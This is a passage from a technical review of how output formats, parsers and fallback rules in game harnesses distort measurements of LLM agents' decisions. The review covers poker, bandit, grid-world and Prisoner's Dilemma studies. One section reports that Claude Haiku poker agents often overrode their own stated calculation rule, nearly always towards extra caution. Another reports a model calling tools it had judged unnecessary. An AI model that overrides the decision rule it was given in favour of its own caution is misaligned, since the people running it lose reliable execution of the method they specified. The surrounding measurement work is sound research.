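The longer instructions explain only part of the drop. In a related test, Haiku scored 80.7% when it had to cover the same points in ordinary prose and 52.5% when it had to put them in JSON. Much of this loss came from truncation, since 49% of the JSON responses hit the 2,048-token limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought Haiku's score to 84.0%. None of GPT-4o mini's responses had been cut off, and a higher limit barely improved its score, so something else must have caused its loss. Competition for capacity is a plausible explanation, but these tests can't measure it directly.

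Sonnet's immunity is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the difference to changes in the developer's service, because Sonnet's other scores remained stable.

Fan contrasts these losses with a causal study by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, which found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The study tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in three formats and counted each of the 24 comparisons twice, once at each of two thresholds of statistical significance. The effects it did find went in both directions. JSON lowered accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML, another structured format, raised accuracy on a letter-manipulation task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

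Yuan and colleagues requested the format in the prompt and included a field for reasoning, as in Fan's light schema, which also didn't hurt GPT-4o. Several of their tasks were easy for the model. Their result is evidence that a simple format often does little harm to a capable model, but it can't rule out losses with complicated schemas or harder problems. Their main experiments didn't use masking, so the result isn't evidence about its effects.

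The results for Haiku 4.5 fit the same explanation. Lee and colleagues found no loss when it answered in JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field, and Fan found a large loss only with the heavy schema. Differences in schema, token limits and task difficulty can explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies.

In Fan's study, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the mathematics problems when it could reason freely, but 10% under forced function calling, which requires the model to respond with a tool call. Its score fell because it went straight to filling in the arguments. This is the study's most worrying result for agents, since a game harness that forces a tool call every turn could make a capable agent look bad at strategy.

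### Closed frontier models

Recent closed models seem less affected by format requirements. In tests by Lee and colleagues, requesting a format caused little or no average loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, although the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. The researchers couldn't tell why because the developers don't disclose enough about training. Yuan and colleagues likewise found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

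Enforcing a format can still badly hurt performance when the model is less familiar with that format. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

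Fan also tested a larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 competition problems. Its accuracy was 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with JSON, a difference that could easily be chance. Allowing extended thinking before the answer raised the JSON score to 94.7%.

Most of the closed models in these studies are small, inexpensive versions, and nearly all the tasks are exam-style questions. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their findings to function calling, where following the schema is part of doing the task correctly. Few studies have measured how enforced schemas affect the moves of frontier agents in games.

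### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to follow a format. Lee and colleagues did this by first asking the model the question without mentioning a format, then asking it in a second call to put its answer into the required structure. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in two. Giving the model a hidden scratchpad before a single structured answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

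*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* tests a method in which a model first writes a draft without restrictions, then uses constrained decoding to produce its answer with the draft in context. On school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.24% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters.

The earlier game example suggests why a draft helps. If the model has just written `DECISION: A`, it might give `A` a probability of 97%, `B` 1% and everything else 2%. *Z* is then 0.98, and the masked model plays A about 99% of the time. Stating a conclusion first makes a mismatch less likely, though the model can still write a different action.

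A separate formatting call can introduce new errors. When Qwen3 8B reformatted its answers to logic puzzles as LaTeX, accuracy fell by 36 points if the prompt described the grammar but gave no examples. Adding examples eliminated the loss. Since the model had already answered the puzzles, either it garbled its answers while reformatting them or the scoring software failed to extract them.

Two calls also use roughly twice as many tokens. The time added by enforcing the format varies widely with the setup. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on one test, whereas in Ray's calendar test it added only 0.06 seconds to a 1.63-second response. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the model reasons freely and then switches to constrained decoding for the final answer within the same call, which added fewer than 15 tokens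 in their experiments.

### Fewer rejected actions, but perhaps more misread ones

In the example conversion matrix, an agent that intended A took no action 4% of the time and took B 0.96% of the time when the harness discarded unreadable output.

Suppose constrained decoding turns all of these faulty outputs, 4.96% of the total, into valid moves and leaves the others unchanged. If *q* is the share of repaired outputs that contain the intended action, the probability that an intended A becomes B is 4.96% × (1 − *q*). Misread actions fall to about 0.5% if *q* is 90%, because the parser no longer has to infer a move from loose prose, but rise to about 2.5% if *q* is 50%. The rate stays the same if *q* is about 81%.

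Enforcement therefore removes rejected actions but may increase or reduce misread ones. *q* is probably high for a model that states its conclusion first, but may not be for a small model that must answer immediately. Ray's results can't be used to estimate *q* because his wrong answers include reasoning errors as well as conversion errors.

The harness log shows no formatting errors in either case, because every move is valid. With an open-weight model, researchers can recover some of the missing evidence by recording *Z* at each step. A low value means that the model gave most of its probability on that turn to text the grammar didn't permit.

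## How often does a well-formed action differ from what the model decided?

When a model states its decision and then writes a valid action, the two disagree in about 1% to 2% of cases. That figure comes from three models and excludes responses that broke off early. Other studies report that agents often fail to act on what they know, and one found this in most of their decisions. Much of that failure seems to happen before the model settles on an action, so it is poor decision-making rather than an action-formatting error.

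### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

Wang splits each poker decision into two steps. The agent first reasons to a stated conclusion, then turns that conclusion into an action. Only a mismatch between the conclusion and the action is an action-formatting error.

The agents played Texas Hold'em at tables of four, with the same model in every seat. Wang ran 200 hands each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Each seat had different instructions, and only one seat's instructions asked for reasoning followed by a DECISION line. Haiku and DeepSeek also played separate diagnostic hands, in which every agent wrote a DECISION line along with its estimated chance of winning, the chance needed to break even and the rule for comparing the two.

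Wang identified the model's conclusion in two ways to find out how often the action contradicted it. The first used the DECISION line, an explicit tag. The second used the phrase parser mentioned earlier, which looked for wording such as "should raise" in the reasoning.

| Model | Mismatch, phrase parser | Responses with a phrase found | Mismatch, tag | Responses with a tag found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
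| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

DeepSeek returns its reasoning in a separate field, so the phrase parser had almost no text to search and found a conclusion in only three responses.

### Mismatches that the parser creates

The phrase parser misread agents that mentioned several actions because it took the last matching phrase as the conclusion. If an agent writes "I should raise. With a weaker hand it would be best to call", and then raises, the parser records a call and counts a mismatch, although the agent did what it had decided. Taking the first match instead would fail when an agent considers calling and then settles on a raise.

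A little arithmetic shows how far this can distort a result. In a two-option game, let *μ* be the share of decisions in which the action really differs from the conclusion, and let *e* be the probability that the researcher's parser misreads the conclusion. If the two are independent, the measured mismatch is

*μ*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *μ*)*e*

When *μ* is 1% and *e* is 25%, the measured rate is 25.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the parser. A researcher who trusted that rate would conclude that the agent contradicts itself in about a quarter of its moves.

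The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Haiku's confidence intervals imply about 200 decisions with the phrase parser and about 1,900 with the tag, and the larger number is consistent with the diagnostic hands. Some of the drop from 26.4% to 0.7% could therefore come from the different prompt. But Flash-Lite's rate fell almost as steeply, and its intervals are consistent with a single set of games.

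The tag may also lower the mismatch rate it is used to measure, because stating a conclusion first makes a mismatch less likely. The low rates therefore apply only to agents that state a conclusion first. In the main games, the instructions for the other three seats asked for JSON only, so those agents left no stated conclusion to check, and their rate of miswritten actions could be higher.

### Responses that broke off before the answer

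DeepSeek's 1.4% covers only the 62% of responses that contained a tag. Wang had raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, but the model still sometimes ended its turn before writing the labelled answer. The harness then used a fallback action, and the analysis excluded those responses.

A response with no tag is an action-formatting error if the model had already decided on an action, because the harness played something the model never wrote. Of DeepSeek's 2,036 diagnostic decisions, 1,261 had a tag, about 18 of which contained a mismatch, and the other 775 had no tag. The rate of action-formatting errors could therefore be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the untagged responses count, to 39%, if all of them do. The upper end is unlikely, since in some cases the model may have run out of room while it was still deciding.

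The same calculation for Haiku gives a range of 0.7% to 5.8%. About 14 of its 2,032 diagnostic responses contained a mismatch, and another 104 were cut off or didn't follow the layout. For both models, missing answers were a bigger potential source of error than contradictory ones.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, checked the link between choice and action without using a tag. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move around a small grid, collect a key and unlock a door on the way to a goal. They cut off each stretch of reasoning at up to 80 points, added a fixed phrase to prompt for the answer, and recorded the model's probabilities for the four possible moves.

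At the last of these points, the most probable move matched the model's actual move in all 1,276 decisions. If the decisions were independent, this result would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 0.2%. But both answers came from the same model in nearly the same context, so a bias towards one move would have affected both and produced no mismatch. The answer was also a single direction, which left little room for formatting errors.

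### Agents that override their own calculations

Haiku's poker agents made many more errors in reaching a decision than in carrying it out. In the diagnostic hands, they chose the same action as a reference calculation in 62.1% of decisions. Wang could trace the cause of 653 of the errors. In 38% of these, the agent had misjudged its chance of winning by more than 0.15, and another 29% were close calls. In the other third, 218 decisions, the agent stated plausible figures and the correct rule, then announced something the rule didn't support.

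In 217 of those 218 cases, the agent was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when its rule implied a raise. Wang argues that arithmetic trouble would have produced errors in both directions. But the rule itself causes some of the imbalance. An agent whose rule implies a raise can only deviate towards caution. And when there is no bet to call, the break-even chance is zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Checking a weak hand then breaks the rule but is often sensible.

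When the prompt told the agents to apply the rule mechanically and not to second-guess it, the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. This is better evidence that the agents were choosing to be cautious, because the added instruction would not have fixed faulty JSON.

An older model, Gemma 2 27B, departed from its own calculations far more often. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a multi-armed bandit task, in which it repeatedly pressed one of several buttons with different, unknown average rewards. To do well, it had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others.

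The model was prompted to use a standard method called the upper confidence bound. Each button's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often that button is pressed, and the player picks the button with the highest score. Over 64 games of 50 presses each, the model's written calculations gave the correct button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In another 58%, it made what the paper calls a greedy choice, pressing the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

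Formatting errors probably explain little of this. Under the paper's definitions, every greedy error meant pressing a familiar button instead of an untried one. The harness replaced unreadable answers with random presses, which would have been spread across all the buttons. In another test, the agents tried every button once at the start, and Gemma 2 27B then performed almost as well as the algorithm. A fault in writing or reading the answers should have hurt performance in those games too.

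However, Schmied and colleagues compared the model's calculation with its action, without a stated conclusion in between, so they couldn't show whether the model decided to ignore its scores or decided correctly and then wrote the wrong button.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a poker hand that comes closer to a true execution error. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that folding a ten and a three was the best option, then raised. The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini rate 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models for consistency with the action, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages ranged from 1.53 for the smallest model to 1.88 for o4-mini. These ratings can't be converted into an error rate, and GPT-4.1-mini had to infer each conclusion from prose, as the phrase parser did.

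### Beliefs decoded from inside the model

Researchers have also compared actions with information that the model never wrote down. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated two-option games against an opponent that chose A with a fixed but hidden probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history and allowed only a one-letter reply. The researchers used linear probes on the activations just before the reply to decode the model's estimate of how the opponent played, then worked out which option would have the best payoff given that estimate.

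Always playing that option would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That percentage counts any shortfall, however small, so it would include a game in which the model chose the better option nine times in ten. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. In a two-option game, picking the better option with probability *p* closes 2*p* − 1 of that gap. If the stakes were the same in every game, 34.4% would correspond to picking the better option about 67% of the time.

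Part of the loss came from a bias towards the letter A. When A was the better option, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was better, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. The researchers swapped the labels and found that the bias followed the letter A, not the option listed first.

This bias could be an action-formatting error, in which the model decides on the second option but writes A. It may also be part of how the model chooses. A one-letter reply can't separate these explanations. Swapping the labels in half of the games would reveal the bias, though not its cause. Without the swap, a model that prefers the letter A could appear cooperative in a Prisoner's Dilemma where A means cooperate.

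Sobotka and colleagues report that the gap largely disappeared for a more recent model, GPT-5.4 mini, in games with two options, but returned in games with three. They couldn't probe that model's activations, so this result relies on its reported beliefs.

Okcu and colleagues used decoded beliefs too, but measured the loss in value instead of counting errors. They decoded the model's belief about its position in the grid and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. For a chosen move *a*, the belief–action gap is

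*R* = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of *a*)

where both expectations use the decoded belief. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first.

Some of this gap probably comes from errors in estimating the model's values. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves correctly without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the researchers misjudged what the model valued, a move that served its real preferences would look like a failure to act on them.

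### Tools judged necessary but not called

A model may also identify a tool as necessary and still fail to call it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models in *From Knowing to Acting*. In one run, the model listed the tools a task required but had no access to them. In a separate run, it carried out the task and chose whether to call any tools. The researchers compared the tools it listed and the tools it called with a reference answer.

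On tasks that needed a tool, the models almost always listed the right tools. The table shows how often they listed the right tools in one run but used the wrong set in the other.

| Model | Right tools listed, wrong tools used |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, without extended reasoning | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 6.1% |
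| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, with extended reasoning | 4.3% |

Li and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to missing calls, but "wrong" also covers calls to unsuitable or extra tools. As in the invoice study, a missing call isn't necessarily a formatting error. The two runs were separate, so the model could also have reached a different judgement the second time. The sharp fall for Qwen3 is harder to interpret because some tasks appear to have dropped out. Its percentages with extended reasoning fit a total of 255 tasks instead of the full 310.

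In 42% of tasks that needed no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning correctly judged that it needed none but called one anyway. This suggests that formatting errors don't explain every mismatch between decision and action. A formatting error can easily lose a call, but it is much less likely to produce a complete and valid call to a tool the model had decided against. The model may have called the tool to check its answer, or simply because the tool was available.

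### How far the results agree

These studies appear to disagree partly because they start from different points in the decision.

| Study | Compared with the action | What could go wrong in between |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, tag | Decision stated just before acting | Writing or reading the action |
| Okcu and colleagues, forced choice | Most probable move at the end of reasoning | Writing the action |
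| Dai and colleagues | Written reasoning, as another model interprets it | Deciding, writing, or the judge's reading |
| Schmied and colleagues | The model's own calculation | Deciding, writing or reading |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Decoded belief about the opponent | Working out the best reply, deciding or writing |
| Okcu and colleagues, belief–action gap | Decoded position and inferred values | Deciding, writing, or errors in both estimates |
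| Li and colleagues | Tools listed in a separate run | A new judgement, or writing and carrying out the call |

An agent can therefore execute 99% of its stated decisions correctly and still ignore most of its own calculations. Wang's study is the only one of the six to measure both kinds of failure in the same agents. Haiku broke its own rule in 11.3% of its fully labelled decisions, about 16 times as often as it acted against its stated conclusion. DeepSeek broke its own rule in 3.1% and acted against its stated conclusion in 1.4%, so it had fewer failures overall, but misexecuted conclusions made up a much larger share of them.

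These findings are only partly reconciled, because the low mismatch rates come from different models and tasks than the wide gaps. None of these studies compared a tagged conclusion with the action for Gemma 2 27B in the bandit task, or for the models that replied with a single letter. Formatting errors could be more common in those cases than in poker. Adding a tag would help measure them, but it might also reduce them.

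### Why a written rationale is imperfect evidence of intention

If the model states its decision in a tag, evaluators don't have to infer it from prose, but the model also generates the tag, so the tag can be wrong. If the model decides on B but a bias towards A affects both the tag and the JSON, the two agree and the error goes unnoticed. If only the tag is wrong, an action that matches the decision counts as a mismatch.

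The explanation before the tag is harder to interpret, partly because some of it may justify a choice the model had already made. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where they could identify a written commitment to a move, the preference had settled before that commitment, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

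The reasoning text still influences the action. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The preferred move switched to that choice every time when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. However, an ordinary transcript doesn't show which sentences influenced the choice.

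A model's stated knowledge can also differ from the information it uses. In four of five comparisons, Sobotka and colleagues recovered hidden facts about a game more accurately with probes than by asking the models directly. A researcher who relied on the answers would have underestimated the information available to the models.

Questioning a model separately from its decision can create the opposite problem. In three of the grid-world decisions, gpt-oss-20b moved towards a wall but, when asked about the same position, correctly answered that the way was blocked. It may have detected the wall and moved anyway, or the question may have prompted it to check for a wall it had overlooked while choosing. In the second case, its answer is weak evidence of what it intended.

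## What does the software do with an action it cannot read?

When the parser finds no usable action, the harness can ask again, substitute a default or end the game, and the researcher can later drop the data. Each of these rules can change a study's results even if the model's output stays the same. If 8% of decisions are unreadable, the choice of rule alone can move the measured cooperation rate by 8 percentage points.

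### The fallback rules and their biases

The software can ask the model to try the same turn again, usually without telling the other agents. But if the model picks its tokens partly at random, it may also choose a different action, so a valid "defect" may replace an unreadable "cooperate". In a simultaneous game, the software must also hide the other agents' moves until the retry is finished, so that the model can't respond to them.

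Substituting a default action keeps the game going but, as in the conversion matrices, biases the results towards that action. A random default also biases the results, because it pulls every agent's measured behaviour towards an even split. For example, an agent that always intends to cooperate but whose output is unreadable 8% of the time would appear to cooperate in 96% of rounds.

Ending the game when the software cannot read an action avoids substituting a move that would affect later rounds. However, the data will then contain more early rounds than late ones, so a study would overestimate cooperation if agents tended to defect near the end. The software also has to score the unfinished game, for example as a forfeit in a contest or as walking away in a negotiation.

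Dropping the data avoids bias only if the unreadable decisions would have resembled the readable ones. They may not have, since a model may write more before choosing an unusual move and so hit its token limit more often. Dropping whole games can also discard most of the data. If 8% of actions are unreadable, about 81% of ten-round games between two agents contain at least one (1 − 0.92²⁰).

### A documented case

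Lorè and colleagues combined three of these rules: a default of B, an early end to the game and exclusion from the main analysis. Their harness never prompted a model to correct an unreadable action. It retried only once, and only when the software running the model failed.

Their parser takes the first standalone A or B as the action, so it can also mistake the English article "A" for a choice. If a model replied "A cautious player would choose B here", the harness would play A. This error can only produce A, which always meant cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma. It would therefore add cooperation to the data, while the default adds defection.

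The researchers planned 19,200 games across four types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found 41 unreadable actions and one empty message, in 39 games (0.2%). Falcon 3 7B accounted for 25 of the affected games, Granite 3.3 8B for 13 and Gemma 2 9B for one, while Qwen2.5 7B had none. The version with messages had 26 affected games and the version without had 13. Because of this imbalance, dropping the affected games could create or hide a difference between the two versions.

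The errors may also have become more common as games went on. Of the 39 affected games, 25 ended before round ten. If the harness followed its published rule, the errors in the other 14 occurred in round ten, the last round. If errors were spread evenly across the rounds, only about four would have occurred there.

The study mainly measured switching, or how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. With the affected games left out, agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Lorè and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the default Bs and the unfinished games included. The reduction in switching with messages went from 44.88 to 44.85 percentage points, and none of the 96 comparisons between the two versions gained or lost statistical significance.

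This check covers only two of the possible rules, but a worst-case calculation supports the overall result. Even if agents in the excluded games had switched at every opportunity in one version and never in the other, the average reduction would still be between about 44.6 and 45.0 points. But each of the 96 comparisons used only 100 games per version, so a cluster of errors in one comparison could have a larger effect on its result.

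The check doesn't cover misread actions, but counting the accepted replies that contained anything besides a single letter would help. If there were very few such replies, misreading could not have changed the results much.

### One hundred decisions, several cooperation rates

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in the two-option game. The parser reads 60 as cooperation and 32 as defection, and can't read the other eight.

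| Rule for the eight unreadable decisions | Calculation | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as defection | 60 / 100 | 60.0% |
| Substitute random moves | (60 + 4) / 100 | 64.0% on average |
| Drop them | 60 / 92 | 65.2% |
| Ask again until readable | 60 / 92 | 65.2% on average |
| Count them as cooperation | 68 / 100 | 68.0% |

The figure for asking again assumes that every attempt has the same chances as the first: 60% cooperation, 32% defection and 8% unreadable. The first round of retries then adds 4.8 cooperative decisions on average (60% of 8), the second adds about 0.4, and the total approaches 65.2. Retrying therefore has the same bias as dropping the unreadable decisions, but the other agents see the retried moves and respond to them.

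The rule can also create a difference between two groups of agents. Suppose a second group receives clearer instructions and produces 66 cooperative decisions, 32 defections and two unreadable replies. If the harness counts unreadable replies as defection, the second group's cooperation rate is 6 points higher (66% compared with 60%), even though the clearer instructions may have improved only the formatting. If the researcher drops the unreadable replies, the gap is 2.1 points. If the harness counts them as cooperation, both groups score 68%.

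### Bounds on the true rate

A researcher can avoid choosing a rule by calculating the lowest and highest rates the data allow. Let *n* be the number of decisions, *c* the number read as cooperation, *d* the number read as defection and *u* the number of unreadable ones. If the parser read the first two groups correctly, the share of decisions in which the agent intended to cooperate must satisfy

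*c* / *n* ≤ intended cooperation rate ≤ (*c* + *u*) / *n*

Counting every unreadable decision as a defection gives the lower bound, and counting every one as cooperation gives the upper bound. The bounds differ by *u* / *n*, the share of unreadable decisions. In the example, they are 60% and 68%.

The same notation shows when dropping data is safe. Let ρ be the proportion of unreadable decisions in which the agent intended to cooperate. The true rate is then (*c* + ρ*u*) / *n*, and dropping the unreadable decisions overstates it by

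(*u* / *n*) × (*c* / (*c* + *d*) − ρ)

This error is zero if the agent intended to cooperate at the same rate in readable and unreadable decisions. If it intended to cooperate in only two of the eight unreadable decisions, the true cooperation rate is 62%, and dropping the unreadable decisions overstates it by 3.2 percentage points.

The first group's cooperation rate lies between 60% and 68%, and the second group's between 66% and 68%. The second group could therefore cooperate anywhere from 2 percentage points less to 8 points more than the first, so these data can't show whether the clearer instructions increased cooperation.

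Misread actions widen the bounds further. If up to *k* of the readable decisions may have been misread, the lower bound becomes (*c* − *k*) / *n* and the upper bound (*c* + *u* + *k*) / *n*. With *k* = 5, the range in the example grows to 55–73%.

Lorè and colleagues used a similar method when they measured token probabilities. Their software returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so when A or B was missing from the list, they knew only the highest probability it could have had. This happened in 2,699 of 460,800 measurements, mostly with Granite. They recorded the range of possible values and used the one closest to 50% to avoid exaggerating the model's preference.

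The bounds describe the decisions agents made in the games they played. They don't cover what would have happened under another rule, because a substituted move may have changed every later round. If some games ended early, bounds on full-length results must also allow for the missing rounds.

### What a study should report

A study needs to report the parser's exact rules, the fallback rule, and the number of rejected actions for each model and experimental condition. If errors could build up over a game, it also needs to report the number in each round. Results under both extreme defaults show whether the conclusion depends on the fallback rule. The raw replies are also worth publishing so that other researchers can run them through a different parser.

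None of this measures misread actions, so someone has to read a random sample of the replies the parser accepted. If a reader finds none among 300 replies, the true rate is probably below 1%, but that limit is still higher than the rate of rejected actions in many recent studies.

If the harness retries, the study should report how often the first attempt failed and how many attempts the harness allowed. It should also report whether the model could see its failed attempt, because seeing it can change what the model does next.

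### A failed move can become more likely

Many harnesses leave the failed action in the prompt, add an error message so the model can read what went wrong, and ask again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this works for small models playing Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

The study measures the effect as a corrective gain. For a failed move *a* and the prompt *C* before the attempt, this is

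*G*(*a*) = log *P*(*a* | *C*) − log *P*(*a* | *C* + the failed move and its error message)

*G* is positive if the model became less likely to write the move again and negative if it became more likely. It is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. For a one-token move whose probability rises from 2% to 8%, *G* is ln(0.02 / 0.08), or about −1.39 nats.

Across eight models, the average gain was −1.38 nats per token, so a typical failed move became about four times as likely per token. Four of the models showed a clear increase in repetition, and Qwen3 0.6B had by far the largest (−5.45). Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite effect (+0.66).

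To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Move received." The failed move still became more likely by 1.34 nats per token, almost the entire effect. The content of the error message made no clear difference on average. The models seem to have copied the move because it was in the prompt.

However, the average comes mainly from moves that the models would rarely have made. Gumaan created most of the failures by altering a correct move, and nearly half of the test moves started with a probability below 1% per token. In real play, failed moves are usually ones the model was likely to write.

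The record of a failed move made the model less likely to repeat it when the move's initial probability was above 30%. A model that always took the most probable token would have written such a move 91% of the time before the attempt and 38% of the time afterwards. For moves with an initial probability below 1%, the figure rose from 0% to 22%.

### Ways to stop the repetition

Gumaan also had two of the models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, play complete games under different retry rules. The table shows how often a failed move exactly repeated an earlier failed one.

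| What the harness does after a failure | Exact repeats |
|---|---|
| Shows the failed move and an error message | 72% |
| Also instructs the model not to repeat failed moves | 71% |
| Describes the failure without showing the move | 75% |
| Deletes the attempt and asks again | 94% |
| Shows the failure and blocks previously failed moves during generation | 3% |

Deleting the attempt worked worst because these models always took the most probable token, so the same prompt produced the same move. A model that picks tokens partly at random can produce a different move on a retry, but this test didn't cover that case.

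Describing the failure without showing the move did better in the tests of individual moves. Averaged over the eight models, it removed 76% of the increase in repetition, although it made repetition more likely for two of them. It worked less well for moves the model strongly preferred, reducing repetition from 91% to only 60%. This may explain why it didn't help in complete games. Quoting the failed move again in the error message increased repetition.

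Blocking failed moves stopped the models from repeating them, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models tried other illegal moves instead. In Othello, the 500-million-parameter model almost never repeated a failed move under the ordinary rule, but all its moves were illegal.

These results cover only models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and nearly all the failures were readable moves that were illegal or lost the game. The closest to a formatting error was a Sokoban move written as N for north when the rules required U for up. Better-trained models may behave differently. In one family of 1-billion-parameter models, the increase in repetition mostly disappeared after training on human preferences or similar comparisons between answers.

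### When models recover from format errors

*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined format errors directly and in larger models. Twelve models directed a simulated robot arm through 1,503 tasks, such as putting a toy in a box. After a malformed tool call, the model could try again on its next turn. The table gives the number of tasks for six of the models.

| Model | At least one format error | Later made a valid call | Later changed the scene | Never made another valid call |
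|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1,351 | 1,351 | 404 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1,304 | 1,244 | 1,127 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 499 | 489 | 477 | 10 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 368 | 309 | 21 | 59 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 77 | 39 | 35 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Most format errors were temporary. For every model, at most 4% of all tasks ended without another valid call after an error. Wang and colleagues conclude that format errors don't explain much of the difference in performance between models.

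That percentage overstates how easily some models recovered, because it includes tasks that had no error. RoboBrain2.5-8B failed to recover in about half of the tasks where it made an error. Models also didn't always make progress after making a valid call. MiMo-Embodied-7B returned to the correct format in 309 tasks but went on to move something in only 21 of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol never recovered from any of its five errors. Each affected task had only one malformed turn, which must have been the last, so the model probably wasn't stuck in a loop. It may have stopped without calling the action that ends the task.

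The robot results are compatible with the finding that small models repeat failed moves, because the two studies measured different things. Gumaan counted exact repeats of a move, while Wang and colleagues counted a model as recovered if it made a valid call at any later point. Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-8B averaged more than three malformed turns per affected task. A robot working alone can still recover after a few wasted turns, but a game that allows only one retry would permanently reject many of those actions.

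### How long to keep the failed attempt

In the software-repair agent by Yang and colleagues, the harness responds to malformed output with an error message and asks again until the output is valid. It deletes past error messages, except the first, only after the model has produced valid output. This timing lets the model use the feedback while it corrects the error, and the deletion keeps old messages from filling later prompts.

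Yang and colleagues didn't report a separate test of this rule. They found that the agent solved 18% of problems when the harness shortened older command outputs to one line, compared with 15% when it kept the full history. This suggests that clutter in the prompt can hurt performance, but most of those outputs were ordinary results, not format errors. For small models, removing only the error messages may not be enough, since the models could still copy the malformed text.

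A game harness usually can't keep prompting a model until it returns a valid action, because the other players are waiting. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of failing, three attempts would leave about 0.05% of actions unreadable. Real failures tend to repeat, so the actual share is likely to be larger. The harness still has to handle those cases with a default action, a forfeit or an exclusion.

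## What do mistaken actions do to cooperation in repeated games?

A single mistaken defection can set off a long run of retaliation, even between two agents that both prefer to cooperate. Two players who copy each other's last move and occasionally make mistakes eventually average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. More forgiving strategies lose only a few hundredths of a point when 1% of actions go wrong. The harness also affects the outcome, because a default action biases the mistakes in one direction.

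### Mistakes in game theory

Economists were studying mistaken actions by 1975, when Reinhard Selten proposed a test for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own. He gave every action a small probability of happening by accident, as if the player's hand trembled, and then let those probabilities shrink towards zero. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy remains a best reply throughout some such sequence of shrinking probabilities.

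For example, suppose two players get one point each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both plan to choose B, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other player chooses A by accident with probability ε, choosing A earns ε on average and choosing B earns nothing, so the equilibrium fails Selten's test.

Tit-for-tat has a similar weakness in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In a long game without mistakes, two such players always cooperate, and neither could do better by deviating. If one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round. A player who ignored the mistake would instead earn 3 in each later round. So when mistakes are possible, tit-for-tat is no longer a best reply to itself.

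Selten's analysis lets the probability of a mistake approach zero, but a harness's error rate stays above zero. Later work on the Prisoner's Dilemma kept the error probability ε fixed and looked for strategies that perform well despite mistakes.

### How four rules recover from one mistake

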